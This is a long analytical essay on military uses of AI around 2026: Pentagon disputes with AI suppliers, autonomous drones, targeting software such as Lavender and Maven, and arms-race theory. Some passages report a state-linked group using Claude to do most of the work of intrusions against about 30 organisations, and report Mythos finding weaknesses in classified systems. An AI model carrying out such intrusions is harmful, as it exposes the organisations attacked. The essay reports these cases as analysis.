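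The two rulings are closer than they look, because Lin also said that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that a customer may reject a seller's terms, but under Lin's ruling the government may not use its other powers to punish the seller for them. The reliability argument is a good reason to keep Claude out of a command system, but a poor reason to stop a contractor from using it for an unrelated civilian customer. The NSA's reliance on Mythos is awkward for the Pentagon but not a contradiction, because a model that refuses a request does less harm in a security test than in a battle.

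Neither side has clearly won: Hegseth celebrated the September ruling on social media, but Lin's order was still in force after it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

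### The request to pause cryptography research

In the Anthropic dispute, a company tried to limit the government's use of AI, but the government has reportedly also tried to restrict AI companies' research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times report of 3 December 2026. According to the Times, the NSA had asked both companies some weeks earlier to stop their research on cryptography and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency.

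Codebreaking research is plainly dual-use, because anyone who finds a weakness in a cipher can either warn its users to replace it or read their messages. The NSA's job includes both protecting American secrets and breaking foreign codes. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making much faster progress than expected. The companies had not broken the encryption in common use, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

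Anthropic (2026) published the two companies' joint reply on 5 December. They confirmed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but said these posed no immediate threat to the public. Newer standards, designed to resist quantum computers, use different mathematics and do not have these flaws. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They argued that American laboratories are not the only ones, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. They did not mention the NSA's request or announce a pause.

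That argument is strongest if rivals are close behind, because defenders then need the warning. If rivals are years behind, research that thieves could steal may help them more than it helps defenders. VandeHei says it isn't clear whether every company paused. Barrett (2026) reported on 8 December, in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, that the NSA has since disputed the reports and denied that it is slowing AI.

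### Who sets the limits

In the Anthropic case, the Washington judges wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks. This has democratic appeal, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. But most of these uses are secret, so voters cannot judge them, and a supplier that refuses is one of the few outsiders in a position to object.

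The effect of a company's refusal depends on what its competitors will agree to. Anthropic could not stop the Pentagon from pursuing autonomous weapons or surveillance, because by May the department had agreements with eight companies. However, Google's agreement reportedly contains limits much like Anthropic's.

 Mythos was different because the NSA had no ready substitute for it, and the agency went on using it in spite of the ban.

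The government has been restricting the companies' models before their public release. In June the White House asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request to an American company before a launch. In August officials told the leading laboratories that the government would review new models for their ability to help make biological weapons or break into classified systems. VandeHei reports that the administration has since rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime".

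These reviews do not cover open models, including many of the Chinese ones. Nobody can withdraw such a model once people have downloaded it, and ChatBIT's developers ignored the terms of Meta's licence. A contract binds only the company that signs it, and the Pentagon can change its own directives. Congress could write limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance into law. Those limits would bind the Pentagon whichever company's model it used, but not the PLA.

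## New kinds of warfare and what AI has done in wars so far

Armies have used AI in several wars, and many writers have concluded that a new kind of warfare has arrived. The analyst Can Kasapoğlu of the Hudson Institute describes the war in Ukraine as "fought at machine speed and dictated by algorithms". The Australian Army Research Centre calls drones a structural shift in military competition. But War Room (2025), an online journal of the US Army War College, argues that some changes that looked revolutionary were temporary adaptations, and that Ukraine's growing use of drones has not given it a decisive advantage.

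A faster or cheaper way of doing an old job can matter a great deal without being a new kind of warfare. In the 1960s American aircraft flew hundreds of sorties against the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam and failed to bring it down. A single raid with laser-guided bombs did so in May 1972, but air forces had been bombing bridges for decades. The Battle of the Coral Sea, in May 1942, was a new kind of warfare. Two fleets fought each other with aircraft without their ships ever coming within sight of one another, which no fleet of 1900 could have done, however many battleships it had.

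One test of each use of AI is whether an earlier army could have done the same thing with more people, time or money. The American strategist Andrew Krepinevich argued in 1994 that technology alone did not produce a military revolution. Armed forces also had to change how they fought and how they were organised, and the gain in effectiveness was often tenfold or more. By his standard, a fall in price can lead to a new kind of warfare if it is large enough to make both sides fight differently.

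### Drones that hold on to a target

The front in Ukraine is full of small drones that pilots fly using video from an onboard camera. Both armies jam the radio link between pilot and drone, and the link often fails in the last few hundred metres before the target, when the drone is low and close to the enemy's jammers. The usual solution is target lock, in which the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen while the video still works, and software on the drone steers towards it even after the link has failed.

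Much of this software is free. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* mentions YOLOv8 ("You Only Look Once"), a program that draws boxes around objects in a video frame and gives each box a label and a confidence score, such as "truck, 0.86". Another program follows the chosen box from frame to frame. If the box drifts to the right, the drone turns right until the box is back in the middle. The newspaper compares this to the focus tracking on a good camera.

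CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that this kind of guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, so units needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures are consistent, since a 12 per cent hit rate means about eight drones per hit (1 ÷ 0.12) and a 75 per cent rate means about 1.3. The report draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers.

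The figures are less reliable than they look because many of the people who supplied them make or buy the drones. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company sells guidance modules, told the Kyiv Independent that his products had raised one brigade's hit rate from 20 to 80 per cent, results the newspaper called preliminary. He also says in *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (The Strategist, 2026) that the industry needs standard tests of how such drones perform in battle. A large improvement is still believable because pilots describe it too. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025), a pilot with the call sign Mex says he could not have hit an apparent tank 20 kilometres away without the software.

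Ukraine began buying 10,000 of these drones in 2024, when it built nearly 2 million drones of all kinds, so about one in 200 had the software. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate that the army wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025, and expected a twelve-fold increase in killing power. The twelve-fold figure seems too high, because if half of a fixed number of drones became four times as likely to hit, total hits would be only two and a half times as high. By August 2026 a Ukrainian official counted more than 70 AI and computer vision systems at the front, but that is a count of products, and some may be on only a few drones.

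Ukraine's stated policy is that a person must decide on every strike. With target lock, the pilot decides by marking the target, although the software has some influence. Mex said his system had learned to recognise cars and motorcycles, and that if he placed his mark near a car, it would shift the aim onto the car. This helps on an empty road, but if an army lorry and a bus were side by side, it could change which one the drone hits.

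Target lock is an old technology that has become much cheaper. In 1972, the American Maverick missile could already home in on a television image of a tank after the pilot had locked it on and turned away. A modern Javelin anti-tank missile, which also locks onto an image, costs roughly $200,000, while Azhnyuk's cheapest module costs about $150 and fits on a drone that costs a few hundred dollars.

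Such low prices have begun to change how both sides fight. RSIS's *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, describes Ukrainian drones that fly 30 to 200 kilometres and guide themselves to supply trucks. Analysts counted 130 such strikes on logistics vehicles in May 2026, when Russia had its first monthly net loss of territory in years. The commentary gives the drones much of the credit for that loss, though 130 vehicles are few for an army of that size and other causes may have mattered more. The advantage may also have been brief. In early December, Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, cited a Ukrainian officer who thought light drones of this range, with warheads of up to 5 kilograms, could no longer disrupt supplies.

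### Drones that choose a target

Russia's V2U, a small attack drone, is probably an autonomous weapon. A drone that pursues a vehicle its pilot marked does not qualify, because a person selected the target. In March 2025 CSIS found no real autonomy on the battlefield, and that June the Institute for the Study of War still thought the AI revolution had not arrived. By April 2026, CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* had concluded that Russia had "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat", and that the system had killed or injured civilians.

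Ukraine's military intelligence says Russia's V2U drones search for and select targets on their own. Ukrainian specialists who examined captured V2Us found none of the parts an operator would need to control them, but did find a computer capable of running image recognition. According to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), the computer was an Nvidia module on a Chinese circuit board. V2Us have flown in small groups, apparently using painted markings to recognise each other.

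If a drone has no radio, nobody can confirm its target at the last moment, but that doesn't prove the drone chose the target. A cruise missile flying to stored coordinates doesn't need a radio either. The same doubt applies to the V2U attacks on petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026, which Gwara Media (2026) reported on the word of an adviser to Ukraine's president. Petrol stations don't move, so the drones could have flown to stored coordinates. A V2U that searched a road and then hit a moving truck would be much better evidence. Most of the technical findings also come from one side in the war, although CSIS compared them with posts from more than 150 Russian Telegram channels.

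More autonomous weapons are coming. Kryzhanivska reports that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that used an autonomous guidance system, and that some Russian designs can find, select and hit targets without an operator. They run on hobbyist computers such as the Raspberry Pi, or Chinese equivalents costing about $100.

Israel's Harpy drone has been able to select targets autonomously since the 1990s, by searching for enemy radars and diving into them. It finds radars by their signals, which buses and ambulances don't emit. A drone that recognises targets by their appearance can attack many more kinds of object, but it can also make many more kinds of mistake. Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher, told the Kyiv Independent that Ukrainian systems, which were trained mostly on footage from cheap analogue cameras, could tell a person from a tank but not a soldier from a civilian.

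Of the ways armies now use AI in drones, this comes closest to being new, because adding more pilots doesn't help when jamming blocks their signals to the drone. Both armies also get around jamming without AI, by flying drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable. Jammers can't block the signal in the cable, so a pilot can stay in control for as far as the cable reaches.

### Target lists in Gaza

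Israel's war in Gaza is the best-known case of a military using software to recommend targets. Most of the details come from an April 2024 article in the Israeli magazine *+972* by the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. All six had served in the war and worked with the systems.

By their account, a program called Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to an armed group. It had learned from data about known militants to look for habits such as changing phones often or sharing a messaging group with another suspect. At its peak it marked 37,000 people as suspects. Some officers spent about 20 seconds on each before approving an attack, mainly to check that the person was a man. The army had examined a sample of several hundred names and found the program right about 90 per cent of the time.

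One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could go through all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If the 10 per cent error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it had no real connection with an armed group. These errors are hard to catch in 20 seconds, because confirming that a target is a man doesn't show whether he is connected with an armed group.

The Israeli army denied the central claim, telling *The Guardian* that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described the system as a database for comparing intelligence sources and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Both accounts could be partly true if the rules required a full examination and some units skipped it. Outsiders can't settle the matter without the army's records of who approved which strikes and how long each approval took.

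A second system, the Gospel, recommends buildings as targets. Aviv Kochavi, who led the armed forces until January 2023, said that year that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the system produced 100 a day. That is 730 times the earlier rate, though he didn't say whether the new targets were as important as the old ones.

Intelligence officers have always compiled target lists, but no army has enough analysts to score a population of 2 million by hand. Air forces used to run short of targets in a long campaign, which limited how much they could usefully bomb. Software can remove that limit, which changes how an army fights even if each step is familiar.

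### One strike, step by step

The United States has published more about its Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds. The system grew out of Project Maven and was in heavy use when the United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. The table follows an imaginary strike on a missile launcher. It combines the stages of American targeting in Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) with the description of the software in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*.

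| Step | What software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Nothing | A commander asks for ways to stop missile launches. |
| Collection | Maven puts satellite, drone and signals data on one map. | Staff direct the sensors. |
| Detection | Image recognition draws a yellow box around a possible launcher. | An analyst accepts or rejects the label. |
| Target list | Maven compares the site with intelligence databases. | Intelligence officers list the target and keep a "no strike" list of places such as schools. |
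| Weapon | A program ranks aircraft and missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike. | A specialist chooses one. |
| Law | Maven may offer an assessment. | A lawyer advises the commander. |
| Order | Maven helps to draft the plan. | Officers approve the attack and send the order to a unit. |
| Strike | The missile steers itself to the coordinates. | A crew launches it. |
| Assessment | Maven reviews the damage and can suggest new targets. | Analysts decide whether to attack again. |

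According to The Decoder's summary of a report by *The Guardian*, Maven uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target. Maven is valuable because it saves time. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. In an exercise series in 2023 and 2024, an American corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of a cell that had more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

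CSIS credits Maven with helping to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, which it says is ten times what was possible before. A tenfold increase is hard to believe if it refers to the number of strikes, because the American-led coalition fired about 500 cruise missiles at Iraq in a single day in March 2003. It is more plausible if it refers to how many targets a given number of staff can process. Planners may also have chosen many of the first day's targets weeks earlier, so the pace over a longer period is more informative. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

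On the first day, an American cruise missile hit a girls' primary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. According to the Pentagon's preliminary findings, the building had once belonged to the military base next door and was fenced off between 2013 and 2016. American intelligence records still showed it as part of the base. The mistake therefore began with the target list, and the later steps did not correct it.

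It isn't clear whether AI contributed. Officials told *The New York Times* that the cause was probably human error, not new technology. Old records have caused such disasters without AI. In May 1999, American bombers relying on outdated maps destroyed part of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Defense One argues that in Minab the process moved too fast for people to check it. This suspicion is reasonable, but proving it would require knowing how long anyone spent on that target. An officer with an hour to check might have compared the record with a recent satellite photograph and noticed the fence.

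### Language models in Venezuela and Iran

Maven's image recognition is older than today's chatbots. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's model Claude to classified networks, and Maven's language tools have relied on Claude since then. News organisations reported that planners used Claude for the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in early 2026, and then in Iran, where the attacks began two days after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's contract terms.

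The fullest report on Iran appeared in *The Washington Post*. The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) repeats its main findings. Three people familiar with Maven said it was helping to find and rank targets during the campaign, and two said most parts of the armed forces used Claude alongside Maven every day. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation, confirmed publicly that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools", but did not name any. It is therefore fairly certain that Claude was in use, though much less clear which decisions it affected.

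Accounts of Claude's role in Maven differ. Klare writes that commanders can use Claude to list targets by type, such as radar stations, and rank them by importance. In Defense One's assessment, Claude does not recommend targets directly but connects Maven's other parts and makes them easier to use. An officer might type "Which launchers near the coast have moved since yesterday?" and get an answer that would otherwise require searching several databases. That answer then influences what the officer attacks, even if Claude never recommended a target.

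An unnamed official quoted in a recent book on Maven claimed that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Nobody has published measurements to support this. Even if the claim is right, officers have drawn up campaign plans for two centuries, and drafting an air campaign faster does not make it a new kind of warfare. Planning with language models would look new if a model devised an operation that a human staff could not have devised or controlled, such as one that redirected thousands of drones every minute. No published account of Venezuela or Iran describes an operation like that.

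### Finding weaknesses in networks

In June 2026 American officials disclosed that intelligence agencies had tested Anthropic's model Mythos on the government's own secure systems. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that it "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours", citing General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) reports a weaker claim from an unnamed official, who said that Mythos had identified certain weaknesses within hours but had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time.

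Exploiting a weakness takes more than finding it. A weakness might be a program that crashes when someone enters a name 10,000 letters long. To exploit it, an attacker must reach that program from outside, find an input that makes it run the attacker's commands, and avoid setting off an alarm. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, and neither version gives the number of systems or the seriousness of the flaws. The weaker claim is safer to rely on. More than 100 cybersecurity specialists wrote to the government that Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and using such flaws but not uniquely so.

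The clearest published case of an attack dates from November 2025, when Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 companies and government agencies. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The attacks succeeded in a few cases, and Claude sometimes invented passwords that didn't work. Anthropic is best placed to know what its own model did, but it published little that would let outsiders check who was behind the attack. The attack was also espionage, which states carry out even in peacetime.

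States could break into each other's computers long before language models existed. The Stuxnet program, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009, took teams of experts years to build. AI makes such work faster and reduces the need for experts, which could force defenders to fix flaws sooner. Many organisations take weeks to patch a known flaw, a delay that becomes dangerous if an attacker can use a model to exploit the flaw in an afternoon rather than weeks.

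### Where the methods came from

People who tell the common story expect techniques from Go to be at work in these systems. Most of the techniques have another origin.

| System | Main method | Connection with game-playing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Target lock in Ukraine | Image recognition | None known |
| V2U | Probably image recognition | None known |
| Lavender | Scoring people by their likeness to known examples | None known |
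| Maven's detection of objects | Image recognition | None known |
| Claude and Mythos | Language model | Indirect, through reinforcement learning |

Image recognition advanced sharply in 2012, four years before AlphaGo's match in Seoul. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network on 1.2 million labelled photographs and won an annual contest with an error rate of about 15 per cent, against 26 per cent for the runner-up. AlphaGo's designers, who included Sutskever, then used the same type of network to read a Go board as if it were a picture. Go programs therefore borrowed from the image-recognition methods that drones now use.

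The first version of YOLO appeared in 2015. Its main inventor, Joseph Redmon, stopped doing computer vision research in 2020 because he could no longer ignore its military uses. His concern was justified, and it was unrelated to AlphaGo.

The language models are more closely connected to game-playing AI, because companies now train them partly by reinforcement learning, which DeepMind also used to train AlphaGo. This training suits the search for software flaws because a test can show whether an attack worked. Anthropic has not published enough about Mythos to show how much of its skill comes from such training. The link would also be a shared principle rather than a reused part of AlphaGo, and most of a language model's knowledge of software comes from training on existing code.

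Even Shield AI, which bought the maker of the dogfighting program Falco, has relied on camera images in Ukraine. The Kyiv Independent watched a test in which the company's V-BAT reconnaissance drone photographed a car and sent the images to a cheap attack drone, which used its own camera to find the same car. Light rain blurred the attack drone's camera, and the drone went off course for about 20 minutes before recovering. The clearest military use of self-play is in training machine pilots, and there is no public evidence that a machine pilot trained that way has fought in a war.

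### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The United States is reorganising its forces around drones, and Hegseth has cited Ukraine as the reason. According to Vincent, when Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, he said the lesson of Ukraine was that armed forces need a system built to adapt quickly, "not that one type of drone wins wars". This is close to Krepinevich's view that equipment alone doesn't make a military revolution.

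The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would be the 12th combatant command, Peniston (2026) reported in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*. The Army, Navy and other services recruit, train and equip troops, and combatant commands lead them in operations. Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities" too, so that it could buy its own equipment, as the command for special forces already does. Each service will set up its own component under the new command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

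Vincent quotes the approved mission from a memo of 30 November. The command is to lead the department in autonomous warfare by working with industry to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", while "winning the cost exchange", which compares what each side spends. If a defender fires a $4 million Patriot missile at a $35,000 drone, the attacker can build more than 100 drones for the price of the missile. Despite the command's name, the mission as quoted doesn't require machines to choose targets. It refers to unmanned equipment in general, which includes drones that a person flies by remote control.

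The command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027, which is a tight schedule. Owen West, a former energy trader, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL, lead the team preparing it. They gave themselves until 4 December to direct the services to create careers in robotics, until the end of the year to consult Congress about the new powers, and until 7 January 2027 to send President Trump a choice of commander, who will be a four-star officer. They wrote that if Congress doesn't pass the necessary law, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

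The Pentagon is also making Maven permanent. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that it become a formal programme with its own place in the budget, and the department has requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system for the 2027 financial year.

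## Arms race and whether the term fits

A new drone command and a permanent budget for Maven are signs of a military build-up, but an arms race takes at least two states reacting to each other. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre applies to AI a strict definition that the political scientist Michael Wallace gave in 1979. Wallace required "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth" in the military spending of states with roughly comparable forces and closely linked foreign policies. The growth also had to come from the rivalry rather than from domestic politics. He put normal growth at 4 or 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 per cent, sometimes as much as 20 or 25.

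An army that replaces its old radios while its budget grows at the usual rate is only modernising, even if it has a particular enemy in mind. Competition over technology is different again because it need not involve weapons, as with the long rivalry between Apple and Samsung. AI blurs these distinctions because a company can build a model to beat a commercial rival and then supply it to the Pentagon within days.

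The years before the First World War fit Wallace's definition well. The combined military budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary grew by about 3 per cent in 1910, 5 per cent in 1911, 11 per cent in 1912 and 21 per cent in 1913.

### Richardson's model

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist and Quaker, collected those budget figures. He had driven an ambulance in the war, and in the 1930s he tried to describe arms races with a pair of equations. For each state:

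Yearly change in its arms = k × rival's arms − a × its own arms + g

The reaction weight, k, measures how strongly a state responds to its rival's arms. The cost weight, a, measures how strongly the expense of a state's own arms limits its arming. Richardson called g the grievance, meaning anything that leads a state to arm itself regardless of what its rival owns, such as the loss of a province.

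Suppose both states have a cost weight of 1, a grievance of 10 and the same reaction weight, k. Their arms stop changing when k × arms − arms + 10 = 0, so each side settles at 10 ÷ (1 − k). That level is 20 when k is 0.5 and 100 when k is 0.9, even though the grievance is the same. When k is 1 or more, cost never offsets reaction and the arms grow without limit. In this table, both sides start with no arms and adjust once a year.

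| Reaction weight | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 20 | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 15 | 19 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 19 | 41 | 65 | 88 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 21 | 61 | 159 | 573 | No limit |

After two years, a build-up that will level off looks almost the same as one that never will. Armed forces have been buying modern AI in quantity for only a few years, so even good figures might not yet show which kind this is.

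Two states can also arm at the same time without reacting to each other. With a reaction weight of 0 and a grievance of 20, each side settles at 20, as it does with a reaction weight of 0.5 and a grievance of 10. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs evidence of why each state bought its arms.

Sometimes a government supplies that evidence itself. In March 1912 Winston Churchill, who ran the British navy, told Parliament that Britain would start two battleships for every one that Germany added to its existing programme, a reaction weight of roughly 2 for those extra ships. The naval race slowed anyway, because Germany began to spend more of its money on its army. This fits Richardson's result that arms levels settle if the product of the two reaction weights is less than the product of the two cost weights. If both cost weights are 1, a state with a reaction weight of 2 can still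 reach a stable level with a rival whose weight is 0.4, since 2 × 0.4 is 0.8, which is less than 1.

Richardson said his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think", but governments can negotiate, change their leaders or decide that they have enough arms. The equations also treat arms as a single number, which is a fair simplification for battleships but a poor one for software.

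### The security dilemma

States that only want to be safe can still end up in such a spiral. In 1978 the American political scientist Robert Jervis described the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. Suppose the United States stations thousands of attack drones near Taiwan to deter an invasion. Chinese planners notice that the same drones could hit ships in Chinese ports, so they order jammers and more drones of their own. This looks to American planners like preparation for the invasion they were trying to deter.

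AI could make the dilemma worse because it is hard to observe, and planners who can't tell what a rival's weapons can do may assume the worst. Satellite images can show how many drones are on an airfield but not which of them choose their own targets, and a software update could add or remove that ability overnight.

The political scientist Charles Glaser has pointed out that making a rival less safe is not always a mistake, because it may deter an attack. It does harm when the rival's response leaves both sides worse off. Scharre gives the example of poison gas in the First World War. Germany developed it partly out of fear of French work on gas, and the result was more suffering on both sides and little military advantage for either.

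The security dilemma is a poor guide to how a state will behave if it is arming to take something. If China's leaders have already decided to seize Taiwan, American restraint would not reassure them and might encourage them. Much of the disagreement about an AI arms race comes from disagreement about what China's leaders want.

### American spending

Scharre applied Wallace's test in 2021 and found that military spending on AI fell far short of an arms race. Bloomberg Government had counted $5 billion for AI research and development in the Pentagon's 2020 budget, about 0.7 per cent of the total. Scharre later put AI's share at roughly 1 per cent in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez.

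According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. That is about 31 per cent a year, well above Wallace's threshold. But the 2021 figure is less than a sixth of Bloomberg Government's count for the year before, so the two counts must include different things. An extra billion dollars over three years also adds little to a total budget of more than $700 billion.

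The Pentagon's budget request of April 2026 looked much more like an arms race. The Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for the 2027 financial year for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), an office that tests drones and the software to coordinate them. That was 24,070 per cent more than the group's 2026 budget of $225.9 million, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The whole defence request was $1.5 trillion, 42 per cent more than the 2026 budget, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

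Part of the requested increase for DAWG covers work that other offices would otherwise have paid for. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that $53.6 billion of the increase was for "all unmanned efforts", including training and maintenance. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) breaks down the sum.

| Purpose | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | 16.9 |
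| Defending against other people's drones | 14.4 |
| Supplying forces under attack | 13.5 |
| Getting machines to work together | 4.5 |
| Organisation and staff | 4.3 |

Only $4.5 billion of the $1.5 trillion request, or 0.3 per cent, is clearly for AI, and that money is for getting machines to work together. Many of the drones would also carry some AI, but a drone that a pilot steers by radio needs very little.

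Congress also seems unlikely to provide most of the money. The Pentagon put only $1 billion for DAWG in its regular budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. A House bill described by Breaking Defense (2026) contains the $1 billion. In October Hegseth was still asking for about $50 billion in reconciliation money, which may be largely the same sum. He promised "hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year" and millions later. In November Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said the $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

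Beinart (2026) reported in *Coons* that Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel, expected total defence spending for 2027 to be closer to $1 trillion. If $1.5 trillion was 42 per cent more than the 2026 budget, that budget was about $1.06 trillion. So if Coons is right, American defence spending will hardly grow in 2027, let alone by 10 per cent.

American defence spending can look historically high or low depending on the measure. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* calls the bill's $1.07 trillion the largest annual investment of its kind in American history, even after inflation. It also puts the defence budget at only 3.22 per cent of the economy, well below the Cold War average. The committee names China first among the country's adversaries, but it also wants to rebuild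 munitions stocks that proved too small in the operations of 2026, and replacing missiles fired at Iran is not a reaction to China's arms. Rogers likewise spoke of a "hole in the defense budget that Venezuela and Iran have created".

### China's spending and the evidence of reaction

China publishes no total for military AI, so the two states' spending on it cannot be fully compared. China's official defence budget grew by 7.2 per cent each year from 2023 to 2025, which is faster than the rate Wallace treats as normal but slower than the rate he treats as an arms race. Outside estimates of China's total military spending are considerably higher than the official budget, which leaves some of it out.

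Spending may also be the wrong thing to measure. In 1958 the political scientist Samuel Huntington distinguished races in numbers from races in quality, in which rivals keep replacing their weapons with better ones and their budgets may hardly rise. AI could easily produce a race in quality. A $150 guidance module can make a cheap drone several times as likely to hit its target, at a cost too small to notice in a national budget. Scharre's 0.7 per cent is therefore good evidence against a race in numbers but much weaker evidence against one in quality.

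Replicator is the clearest public case of one side reacting to the other. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced it in August 2023 as a plan to field thousands of cheap drones within two years to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. By 2025 it was "limping along", according to Defense One (2026), and late that year the Pentagon absorbed it into DAWG. Earlier, China's PLA had reacted to the US Third Offset by shifting towards AI.

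Both are real reactions, but Replicator was a response to China's ships and missiles rather than to its AI. Neither government has published anything like Churchill's promise of two ships for one. A Chinese order for drone software that cited an American program, or the reverse, would be stronger evidence of an arms race. Hegseth cited the lessons of Ukraine, not China, as the reason for his Autonomous Warfare Command. Armies have long copied what worked in other people's wars, and such copying is usually ordinary modernisation.

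### Computing power

Computing power is easier to compare than military budgets, because a large data centre is visible from space. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia, for the research group Epoch AI. They identified the cooling units on the roofs, estimated how much heat these could remove, and from that worked out how much power the computers could use. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside.

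Horinger has an estimated 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, each about 0.76 times as powerful as Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick. Including some older chips, its total computing power equals about 81,000 H100s. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. The estimate for Horinger is uncertain, with a likely range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or between 3 and 12 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity if the figure for Colossus 2 is right.

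The gap doesn't seem to be closing. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by February 2028, about 1.7 times its capacity in August 2026. The record for the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, the record would grow about sixfold over the same 18 months.

Comparing two sites does not show how two countries compare, however. Somala and Bye (2026) compare the two companies' chip production in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, while Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), of the firm SemiAnalysis, count data centres of every kind in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*. SemiAnalysis sells such data and says published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15.

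| Measure | United States | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 and Horinger, in H100-equivalents | About 1.1 million | 81,000 | 14 times |
| Total computing power of the chips made by Nvidia and Huawei | – | – | About 25 times |
| All data centres, by power capacity | 56 gigawatts | Over 24 gigawatts | About 2.3 times |

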